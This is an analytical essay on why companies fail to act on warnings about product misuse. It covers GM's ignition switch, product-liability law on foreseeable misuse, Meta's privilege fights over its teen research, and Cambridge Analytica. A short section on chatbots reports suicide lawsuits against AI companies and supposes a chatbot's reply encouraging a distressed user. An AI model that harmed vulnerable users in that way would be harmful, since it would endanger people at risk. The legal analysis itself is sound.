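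By then the warning had been with senior staff for some time. In the spring of 2012 a group from GM visited a scrapyard, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and bought scales for weighing fish from a tackle shop to measure the force. An electrical engineer reported the probable cause the next day. In May, more precise tests confirmed that most of the older ignition switches were too weak. That July a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM hadn't recalled the car. They replied that the engineers were still looking for a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. Each department could treat the problem as the other's responsibility, much as each student on the intercom could rely on the other listeners to act.

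GM told the regulator about a deadly ignition switch defect in February 2014, about 20 months after it had good evidence of it. The recall grew to 2.19 million vehicles in the United States. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by the time of its 2015 agreement with prosecutors. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gives a later total of 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

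GM's engineers failed in 2005 to investigate what a stall would do to the rest of the car, and from 2012 the company failed to act on what it knew. Sources disagree about how far up the company that knowledge went. Valukas's report suggests that top management was unaware until 2013, but David Friedman, then acting head of NHTSA, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014) that senior executives had received detailed briefings in about 2012. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of building a corporate defence and of leaving out evidence that GM's leaders regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM later admitted that a vice president had chaired a meeting about the switch in May 2012, and its admissions deserve more weight than a report it paid for. The failure of warnings to reach senior managers therefore explains the early years much better than the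 last two.

### Words to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), in which GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for late reporting, reproduces slides from a training session for GM engineers in January 2008. One slide lists "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. Some are colourful, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque". Others are words an engineer could hardly do without, including "safety", "dangerous", "serious", "failure" and "problem". Another slide offers replacements:

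| Instead of | Engineers should write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Good or bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defect or defective | Does not perform to design |

Some of this advice is defensible. Lawyers can use a careless email against a company in court, and "the wipers ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes" helps an engineer more than "scary for the customer". The slides also included an instruction to follow up any risk that staff identified. But their examples of unhelpful comments included "Dangerous... almost caused accident", which is what somebody sorting through hundreds of reports needs to know. According to the slides, 34% of employees' safety comments about company cars over ten weeks contained inappropriate language. The same presentation listed "not recognizing buds of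 problems" as a recurring reason for recalls.

The slides date from about three years after GM first misjudged the switch, so they can't explain that mistake. Friedman said only that such training "could have compounded" the company's problems. There is better evidence that a single missing word mattered. In its first notice to dealers, in February 2005, GM said that the engine could stall. A senior manager deliberately kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin that replaced it later that year, to avoid attracting the regulator's attention, although customers would naturally use it. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin, and over the next nine years only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

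Misuse reports are especially vulnerable to this kind of editing. A weak switch fails a measurement however it is described, but a tracking tag used by a stalker meets every specification, so only the account of what the stalker did with it reveals the danger. If someone rewrites "he used it to find her" as "a location-sharing issue", the next reader won't know there was any misuse to investigate.

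### People whose job is to warn

Some technology companies employ specialists to raise these concerns. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The workers described three main obstacles. Their companies were organised around launches, which made it hard to get ethics prioritised. Managers wanted metrics, but ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and scattered the knowledge the work depended on.

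The effect of reorganisations is easy to underestimate. An ethics worker without formal authority relies on knowing which engineer will listen and who remembers the previous argument. After a reorganisation, the worker has to start again with a new manager who may never have heard of the problem. Ali and colleagues found that individuals took on considerable personal risk when they raised concerns, particularly people from marginalised backgrounds. The study reports the views of people whose proposals often met resistance, so it can't show how often the resistance was justified. Similar obstacles do appear elsewhere, though. For example, Valukas told Congress that the quality part of GM's bonus scheme was supposed to include safety, but he could not say how anyone measured it.

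Layoffs are an extreme form of reorganisation. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that X, formerly Twitter, had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, including 80% of the engineers working on trust and safety. X took 20% longer to respond to user reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer to respond to reports about direct messages. Slower responses are to be expected with fewer staff, but the company changed much else at the same time.

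It is harder to establish whether the platform became more harmful as a result. Daniel Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech on X was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase, and that it stayed high until at least May 2023. But the rise began just before Musk took over, so layoffs can't be the whole cause, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy. Both sets of figures also concern what users posted, so they can't be used to count the warnings about new products that went unwritten because the people who would have written them were gone.

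### Giving a warning somewhere to go

The simplest countermeasure is to make one named person responsible for each warning until somebody resolves it. The psychologist Thomas Moriarty tested this idea in 1975 by staging thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the radio's owner had asked a neighbour to keep an eye on it, which took almost no effort, 95% of neighbours tried to stop the thief. When the owner had only asked for a light, 20% did. A company shouldn't expect anything like 95%, because pursuing a complaint against one's own employer for a year is much harder than watching a radio for a few minutes.

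Owners also need the power to delay a release, or they may end up like the GM engineer who kept a chart of crashes. Some of the best evidence on stopping work comes from medicine. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) studied 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that introduced a short list of precautions for inserting catheters and allowed staff to stop a doctor who skipped one. Average infection rates fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, and the units changed several things at once. When England ran a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined, so part of the improvement in Michigan may have been a general trend. Product teams will also press harder to carry on than doctors do, because an objection may delay them by a month rather than a few minutes.

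A reporting line outside the product team, like fixed salaries for a misuse team, frees the person who judges a warning from any stake in the launch. It can also help a red team that arrives only after development, when the product team has little wish to hear from it. But independence on paper isn't enough. NASA set up a separate safety office after Challenger. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after years in which NASA had grown used to foam striking the shuttle, the accident board found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. GM's lawyers were outside the product team too, and they waited for the engineers. (Employees who get nowhere inside may go to a regulator or a journalist, if the law protects them.)

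The consent order also barred GM from postponing recall meetings because it hadn't yet found the exact cause or a remedy. The same rule would work for misuse, since a team can agree that stalkers are using its tracking tag long before it knows how to stop them. GM had to protect employees who reported concerns and withdraw its advice about which words to avoid. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, added 35 investigators and started a programme to reward people who spoke up.

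By mid-June 2014 GM had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles, according to a member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. This suggests that warnings had started to get through, but Congress and prosecutors were investigating GM at the time, so the count doesn't show whether the new arrangements would work without that pressure.

The order also required a more direct test, in which GM had to meet NHTSA and work through hypothetical cases to see whether its new procedures worked. A technology company could go further and send an invented misuse report through its own support desk, telling only a few people beforehand that it was a test. The report might describe a man who used a tracking tag to find a woman who was hiding from him. If those facts reach somebody who can delay a launch, the route works. If the report arrives as a privacy query instead,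 the company can compare each version with the one before to find out who changed it.

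## Product liability: the duty to foresee misuse and the risk of knowing about it

Once a company has traced how a misuse report moved through its offices, it has a written record of what it knew and when. If the product later injures someone, that person's lawyers can ask for the record.

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a product. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have built much of it case by case. A claimant usually argues that the maker built the unit badly, that it failed to warn of a danger, or that the product has a design defect, a fault in the design that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Misuse matters mostly to claims about warnings and design. Until the 1960s a maker could often defeat such claims by showing that the customer had not used the product as intended. Courts now generally ask whether the maker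 should have foreseen the misuse, which gives companies a reason to study it, though the study can become evidence against them.

### From intended use to foreseeable use

In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, even if the maker can foresee them. Other courts reasoned similarly. In a case about an ignition switch that let drivers remove the key while the engine was running, a Texas court would not presume that GM should have expected drivers to break the law by leaving a car with its engine on. Another court held that Chrysler had no duty to design its cars so that a child could safely ride a bicycle into the tail fins of a parked one.

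The Eighth Circuit's *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) did most to change this. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on crash drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that a better design would have reduced his injuries, not that the steering had caused the crash. GM answered that it had no duty to make a car safer to crash in. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case.

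The appeals court reversed that decision. The judges noted that cars travel fast and close together, and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of them are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. The court held that a maker that knows this can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't intend its cars to crash. It must take reasonable care to protect people in a collision, though it need not build an "accident-proof or fool-proof" car. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair was defective. In 1977 the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned the rule from that case.

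A crash isn't necessarily misuse, but GM's defence in *Larsen*, that it hadn't intended what happened, was the one makers used against misuse claims. If that defence fails for a collision the maker could predict, it is hard to see why it should work for predictable carelessness.

### How exactly must a maker foresee it?

The outcome of *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), decided by the Maryland Court of Appeals, depended on how precisely a manufacturer must foresee an accident. In June 1969, a 15-year-old girl tried to scent a lit candle by pouring Fabergé's Tigress cologne onto it, just below the flame. The cologne caught fire and burned Nancy Moran, 17, who was standing nearby.

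The cologne was 82% alcohol, and its vapour could ignite at 73°F (23°C), about the temperature that night. The bottle carried no fire warning, although the spray version did. Testimony from two Fabergé officials indicated that the company knew the cologne was flammable and had foreseen that it might be dangerous near a flame. The jury awarded Moran $27,000, and her father $2,701.34 for medical bills, but the trial judge overturned the verdict.

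In *Moran v. Williams* (1974), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland asked whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenage girls would try to scent a burning candle with its cologne. The court decided that nobody could have foreseen that, so Fabergé won again. Maryland's highest court asked instead whether the company could foresee that somebody would bring cologne near a flame at home. It held that a jury could reasonably think so, in which case it didn't matter that the girls were trying to scent a candle. The court restored the verdict against Fabergé. It also noted that a warning would have cost only some extra printing on a label, so even a modest risk would justify one.

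A lawsuit over stalking would raise the same issue. Makers of luggage trackers could predict that somebody would use one to find a person, even if they could not predict that a particular man would hide one under the lining of a car boot.

Almost anything is foreseeable if a lawyer describes it broadly enough. The Maryland judges excluded some cases, such as the customer who insists on shoes two sizes too small, but they admitted that courts had disagreed about very similar accidents. One court had let a jury decide whether a maker should have expected paint to splash into someone's eye, while another had ruled that no maker could foresee the same accident with cleaning fluid.

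A company's advertising can be a better guide to foreseeable misuse than its instructions. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeals court applied Louisiana law to a crash in which the tread came off a tyre on a Mercury Cougar travelling at over 100 miles an hour. The driver died and a passenger was badly hurt. Goodyear had tested the tyre only up to 85 miles an hour. Ford's owner's manual warned that sustained driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but did not say whether the tyres on the car qualified. The court held both companies liable. Driving at that speed was illegal and reckless, but it was foreseeable because Ford had given the car a powerful engine and marketed it to young drivers who wanted to go fast.

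### A narrower test in Michigan

State legislatures can narrow the duty. In 1995 Michigan passed a law under which a maker is liable for harm from misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The Michigan Supreme Court explained how judges should apply the law in *Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2018).

Iliades operated a 500-ton press that moulded rubber parts. The press stopped when something interrupted the beams of light across its opening. Some finished parts fell to the floor of the press, and he had been trained to switch it to manual before reaching in. He left it on automatic and leaned in so far that his body was behind the beams. Because nothing was interrupting the beams, the press started again and trapped him for about 15 minutes, causing fractures and severe burns.

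A lower appeals court had asked whether the maker could foresee that operators would rely on the light beams alone for safety, and concluded that it could because many did. The Supreme Court found this too broad. A judge must first decide whether and how the worker misused the press, and then whether the maker knew or should have known of that particular misuse when it built the machine. The court said this could be shown if the misuse was common practice or was predictable from the product itself. It sent the case back for the lower court to apply the test.

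The Michigan approach protects makers from the charge that they should have imagined everything, but it suits old kinds of machine better than new ones, because there can be no common practice of misusing a product that isn't yet on sale. A claimant would then have to argue from the product itself, and the maker would reply that the misuse was obvious only in hindsight. Requiring a *particular* misuse to be foreseeable also raises the same problem as the case of the girls and the candle, which is that the answer depends on how specifically the misuse is described. What Iliades did could be described as "leaning into a press to get a part", which sounds foreseeable, or as "climbing past the light curtain with one knee on the guard", which sounds like a freak accident.

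### Unreasonable but foreseeable

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under its Third Restatement of product liability (1998), someone who alleges a design defect generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The Restatement does not require makers to guard against every conceivable abuse.

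Two examples involving chairs show where a maker's duty may end. In the Second Restatement, from 1965, the maker of a chair should expect somebody to stand on it. In the Third, a student climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a bookshelf, and the maker is not liable because the misuse is too unreasonable to design against. People surely do both, so the second example suggests that a maker may sometimes predict a misuse correctly and still have no duty to prevent it.

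Adler and Popper (2019), in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, object to any rule that excuses makers because the customer ignored the instructions. Adler was then a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that regulates household products. They argue that a use can be unreasonable and still be foreseeable. Trimming brush with a lawn mower is unreasonable, but makers know that people do it. Much of what makers call misuse comes from forgetfulness, distraction or impulse, which are harder to change than the design of a mower.

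They go further for regulators than for courts. If an agency could act only against dangers in proper use, it would have to abandon child-resistant packaging, since most children who swallow poison find it where an adult carelessly left it. Even a customer who would rightly lose a lawsuit may have revealed an unsafe product. Adler and Popper do accept a limit for the highly reckless. They contrast teenagers who bit into laundry packets as a dare with the thousands of children under five who took the packets for sweets. (They also describe the Third Restatement as trying to restrict liability to intended uses, which seems unfair, since the comment they cite is about foreseeable ones.)

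The best argument against holding makers liable for misuse is that customers would have less reason to use products properly if they could always recover damages, a view Adler and Popper quote from the Mississippi Supreme Court. This seems weak when the customer risks losing a hand, and it doesn't apply when the victim never used the product, such as a woman who doesn't know there is a tracking tag in her car.

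Victims of malicious misuse face a different obstacle. Makers argue that the criminal's act is a "superseding cause" that breaks the chain of responsibility. Under the Second Restatement, a crime does not excuse a company if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct negligent. In March 2024 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, let three people pursue negligence and product liability claims against Apple over stalkers' use of its AirTag trackers. He dismissed the other claims and said Apple might eventually prove right that the law didn't require it to do more.

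### Apps and chatbots

Internet companies have had an extra defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which generally protects them from liability as publishers of what their users post. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) limited that protection. The messaging app Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. In 2017 one of three young men in a car in Wisconsin opened the filter shortly before they crashed. The car had reached 123 miles an hour, and all three died.

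The parents of two of them sued Snap over the design of Snapchat. They alleged that many young users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew or should have known this from news reports, a petition, and earlier crashes and lawsuits. A trial judge dismissed the case under section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of users' messages. Snap could have removed the speed filter without checking any posts. The court didn't decide whether the design was negligent, and Snap withdrew the filter soon afterwards.

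It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as a product. Product liability developed around physical objects, and courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed product claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia had sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

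That distinction will be harder to apply to chatbots than it was to Snapchat's filter. A missing age check is plainly part of an app's design. A chatbot's sentence that encourages a distressed user looks like expression, but no other user wrote it, and it came from a system that the company trained and tested.

OpenAI has used the traditional misuse defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company over its chatbot, ChatGPT. In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", and pointed to terms of use that he had broken. Breaking the terms may well be misuse, but it doesn't make the misuse unforeseeable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning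 or intent. OpenAI published the estimate after Raine's death, so the figure can't prove what the company knew beforehand, but it would make "unforeseeable" very difficult to argue in a later case.

State governments can avoid the question of what counts as a product by suing under consumer-protection law, as New Mexico did against Meta.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles part of the question for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it is defective. The directive's introductory text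 extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.

The directive does not provide a general remedy for malicious misuse, because the victim still has to show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. But if a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the third party's role does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. A stalker's guilt would therefore not reduce the compensation that the maker of a defective tag owes the victim.

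It also reduces what a maker gains from ignorance. A maker can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the company itself had found out. If a claimant shows a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product is defective. The company may have to compile new documents from information it already holds, so keeping the facts scattered protects it less than before.

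### What it costs to know

Each side in an American lawsuit has broad powers to demand the other's documents before trial. A report in which a company's own staff predicted a misuse is close to ideal evidence for a claimant who must prove that the company should have foreseen it. GM responded to this danger by giving its engineers a list of words to avoid, but a company can also respond by not commissioning the report at all.

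In the model of why it can pay not to look, a free finding could never hurt the maker, because the maker could always ignore it. That is no longer true if the finding can appear in court. Let K be the extra legal cost that a maker should expect after a study finds a serious route to misuse, over and above its ordinary share of the harm. It might take the form of larger damages or a more expensive settlement. Suppose that the maker faces this cost even if it tries to fix the problem, since a fix may not protect everybody. The study is then worth:

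value to the maker = p × (max(sH − F, 0) − K) − c

As before, the study costs $0.4 million and has a 2% chance of finding a route to $50 million of harm. The maker can close that route for $2 million. The table gives the study's value before subtracting its cost.

| Maker's share of the harm | Value if K is zero | Value if K is $4 million | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.01 million | −$0.07 million | Would now refuse even a free study |
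| 50% | $0.46 million | $0.38 million | Would have paid for the study, and now won't |
| 100% | $0.96 million | $0.88 million | Still pays for the study |

The maker that bears half the harm will cancel the study if K, the penalty for having known, is above $3 million. Raising a company's liability can therefore make a study more attractive if it increases the company's share of the harm, or less attractive if it increases the penalty for having known.

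Nobody has a good estimate of K. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a case about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a company rather than compensate the victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which a California appeals court upheld in 1981. The claimants relied heavily on Ford's own crash tests. But Ford had sold the car despite those tests, so the case doesn't show what happens to a company that finds a danger and deals with it.

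In a study of nearly 500 mock jurors, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) found that they tended to punish a company more severely when it had carefully weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Companies that put a higher value on a life, and so had more reason to spend money on safety, were punished no less severely. Real juries may decide differently from people reading a scenario, but the result suggests that a company's lawyers have reason to worry about written risk analysis.

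In a 1997 article on toxic products, the law professor Wendy Wagner made the fullest case that liability rewards ignorance. Someone who blames a chemical for an illness must usually produce scientific evidence that it can cause that illness. Often only the manufacturer can do the research early, and if it doesn't, the claim will probably fail. Testing costs money and may supply the missing proof, so a manufacturer may do better by not testing. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that roughly four in five chemicals in commerce had no toxicity information at all. That fits Wagner's argument, although many manufacturers may have skipped the tests simply because no law required them.

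Wagner's argument applies less strongly to misuse. A woman who finds a tracking tag in her car doesn't need scientific research to show how her former partner found her. She must prove that the maker could have foreseen this use and could have designed the tag differently, but outsiders can often give evidence on both. Ignorance protects a maker best where the harm is gradual and has many possible causes, as with an app's effect on teenagers' mental health.

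Economic theory doesn't give a single answer on whether liability encourages companies to learn about risks. Shavell found that strict liability does so efficiently, as the earlier model suggested. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise Shavell as arguing that the effect of this rule depends on whether courts judge only the company's precautions or also its decision about whether to inform itself. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can give companies too much reason to seek information, because a company that learns the required standard and meets it pays nothing.

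All of this leaves out K, because Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that courts work perfectly and can verify how careful the company was. Such a court would learn nothing extra from an internal report. Real juries have to infer a company's care from incomplete evidence, so they may give an alarming sentence in a report too much weight.

### Meta's lawyers and Meta's researchers

Recent litigation over Meta's research on teenagers shows how the fear of creating evidence can affect a study. The District of Columbia sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had misled consumers. Meta handed over documents that included four sets of messages between its researchers, then tried to take those messages back. It claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer about legal advice confidential.

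Attorney-client privilege has an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia applied it to four Meta documents in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025. The documents dated from between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits about young users. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words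 such as "remove", "block" and "limit".

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to obscure its potential liability. Probable cause is a low standard of proof, and she said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. She rejected the District's other arguments, including the claim that Meta had given up its privilege when an executive publicly denied that it buried unwelcome research. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Meta called the exchanges with its lawyers "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in how it described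 the messages.

A week later a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. It had already produced seven versions of one study, and the wording change discussed in the first two documents never took effect. The slides did change, but anybody could compare the old text with the new. The judge ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions and left the claimants free to try again if those turned out not to exist.

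A Los Angeles court sided with Meta three days after the federal ruling. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, quotes the court's view that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. The two business groups argue that lawyers routinely review drafts for loose wording, such as an employee's guess that reads like the company's conclusion. They also object that Williams refused to consider the employees' sworn statements, which the federal judge had read.

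In May the federal magistrate judge, Peter Kang, again declined to apply the exception but ordered Meta to produce the original slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). On 16 July 2026 the District of Columbia's highest court refused to overturn Williams's orders, without ruling that she was right. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the emergency remedy Meta sought was available only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. The judges found that it did not.

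The federal ruling is persuasive about destroyed evidence but does little to address underanalysis. A careful reader can compare drafts if a lawyer softens a finding, but there is no earlier finding to compare if the lawyer persuades the researchers to ask a narrower question or drop the study. Under the Los Angeles court's approach, the conversation that led to that decision stays private, and rules against destroying evidence do not apply to data that nobody collected.

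Another federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, drew the line between legal and business advice differently in August 2026. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege doesn't protect. She was deciding whether Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, could testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She chose to consider each communication separately, found one exhibit to be privileged, and doubted whether his work, which was on virtual reality, was relevant. Her approach would do more to discourage lawyers from steering research, but it might also lead cautious companies to do less research.

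Research can also embarrass a company outside court. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't publish its user research, because people had misinterpreted and misrepresented it after a famous leak. That may be a fair complaint about the coverage, but it also means K includes bad press as well as damages.

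### Why ignorance is a risky defence

Many lawyers would reply that a company gains little by not looking, since courts can hold it responsible for what it should have known. A 1959 decision, which the Eighth Circuit relied on in *Larsen*, held that manufacturers have a duty to carry out reasonable inspections or tests, after a passenger lost the sight of an eye on the jagged edge of a car's ashtray. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a worker whom asbestos had made fatally ill. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, and required them to keep up with research and test their products. The Third Restatement likewise treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Goodyear's failure to test its tyre above 85 miles an hour did not protect it from liability.

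The model shows how often courts would have to enforce this duty. Suppose a maker that skips the study also pays the $4 million penalty with probability q if its product has the dangerous flaw. This adds an average of $0.08 million times q to the cost of skipping the study. For the maker that bears half the harm, the study is then worth $0.38 million plus that amount, so it covers its cost of $0.4 million if q is at least 25%. Courts would therefore have to penalise makers that failed to look at least a quarter as often as they penalise those that looked and found something.

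Whether they do is unknown. It is far easier to show a jury a report than to prove what a study nobody did would have found. The claimant needs an expert to describe the missing test, the company's expert will call it unrealistic, and hindsight can mislead the jury with or without a report. A duty to test also works better for tyres, which engineers know how to test, than for the misuse of a new kind of software, where experts may not agree on what a reasonable study looks like. Still, a company that relies on ignorance takes a risk, because it gives up the chance to prevent the harm and has no evidence that it took any care if the case reaches a jury.

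### Protecting studies done in good faith

One proposal is to make companies' frank safety reviews confidential. Some American courts have recognised a "self-critical analysis" privilege since 1970, when a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' care. Most federal courts have been reluctant to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to routine safety reviews that a shipping company had held before an accident. The judges thought companies would continue such reviews anyway, because preventing accidents is the best way to avoid lawsuits. That is a reasonable guess about shipping, where the company's own crew and passengers get hurt, but it is less convincing for a company that pays for only a small part of the harm.

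A broad privilege would also be easy to abuse, because a company could send every awkward document through a protected committee. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the claimants' lawyers had complained about Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

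The law already provides a narrower protection for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise delay improvements. A similar rule for misuse studies could prevent claimants from using a study to increase punitive damages if the company had acted promptly on its findings. In the model, that would remove K for a maker that fixes the problem, and the study would again be worth $0.46 million to the maker that bears half the harm. A company that found the danger and kept selling the product would get no protection.

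Wagner proposed to discourage ignorance by shifting the burden of proof. If a manufacturer had not done basic safety tests and its product might have caused someone's injury or loss, the manufacturer would have to prove that the product was not responsible. For misuse, a court could presume that a harmful use was foreseeable if the manufacturer had no record of considering misuse before launch. The manufacturer could rebut this by showing that a competent study would also have missed the danger.

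This would work only if somebody defined an adequate study, because otherwise a two-hour premortem with filed minutes could count as one. The definition would also have to cover who chose the questions. If a tracker maker lets its lawyers remove stalking from the list of topics, it can produce a long and accurate report that covers lost suitcases but omits stalking.

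## Social media: Cambridge Analytica, Myanmar and child safety at Meta

Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, owns Facebook and Instagram. Lawsuits, leaks and parliamentary inquiries have made thousands of its internal documents public, and these often show who at the company knew about a misuse and when. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained Facebook data about people who had never agreed to share it. Soldiers in Myanmar used Facebook to spread hatred of a minority, and adults have used both platforms to find children. All three groups mostly used features that worked as designed.

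### Data about people's friends

From 2007, Facebook let outside developers build quizzes, games and other apps that used data from users' profiles. Anyone who installed an app could give its developer access to their friends' data as well as their own, including where those friends lived and what they liked. The friends could opt out, but only by finding a separate settings page.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them Kogan collected data on as many as 87 million people, more than 300 for each installation. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, bought the data and used it to target political advertisements, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

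People had warned Facebook years earlier. In 2009 Canada's privacy commissioner objected that app developers could get far more information about users and their friends than the apps needed. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling people they could limit posts to friends while letting those friends' apps read them. Sandy Parakilas, who handled developers' breaches of the data rules in 2011 and 2012, told the *Guardian* in 2018 that when he asked for more audits, one executive replied, "Do you really want to see what you'll find?"

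That would be wilful ignorance, but Parakilas recalled the conversation after the scandal, when hindsight could have sharpened his memory. A British parliamentary committee later published an email from October 2012, before the scandal. In it the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubted that leaks were much of a risk, because he couldn't think of a case where data had passed between developers and "caused a real issue for us". He was considering the harm to Facebook and not to the friends. The lack of known cases was also weak evidence, since Facebook could do little to track data once it left its servers.

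Facebook did look at some apps. According to the US government's 2019 complaint, an audit in 2013 found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data. The company chose this real remedy before any scandal, but existing apps kept their access for another year, and Kogan began collecting data for Cambridge Analytica in June 2014.

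The *Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had the data. Facebook removed Kogan's app and asked for written assurances that everyone involved had deleted their copies, but it didn't tell the affected users until the story returned to the news in March 2018. It isn't clear that the advertisements changed any votes. Britain's data regulator found in 2020 that the company had mostly used common techniques, and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy. The better-established harm is that millions of people lost control of their personal information.

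In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion and to document the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. It paid another $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission for telling investors that misuse of data was merely possible when its staff knew it had happened.

Two regulators had described the danger, so a lack of imagination can't explain this case. Until 2013, the record mostly shows a suspicion that Facebook didn't investigate properly. After that, it shows that Facebook understood the danger but acted slowly.

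### The $25 billion judgment

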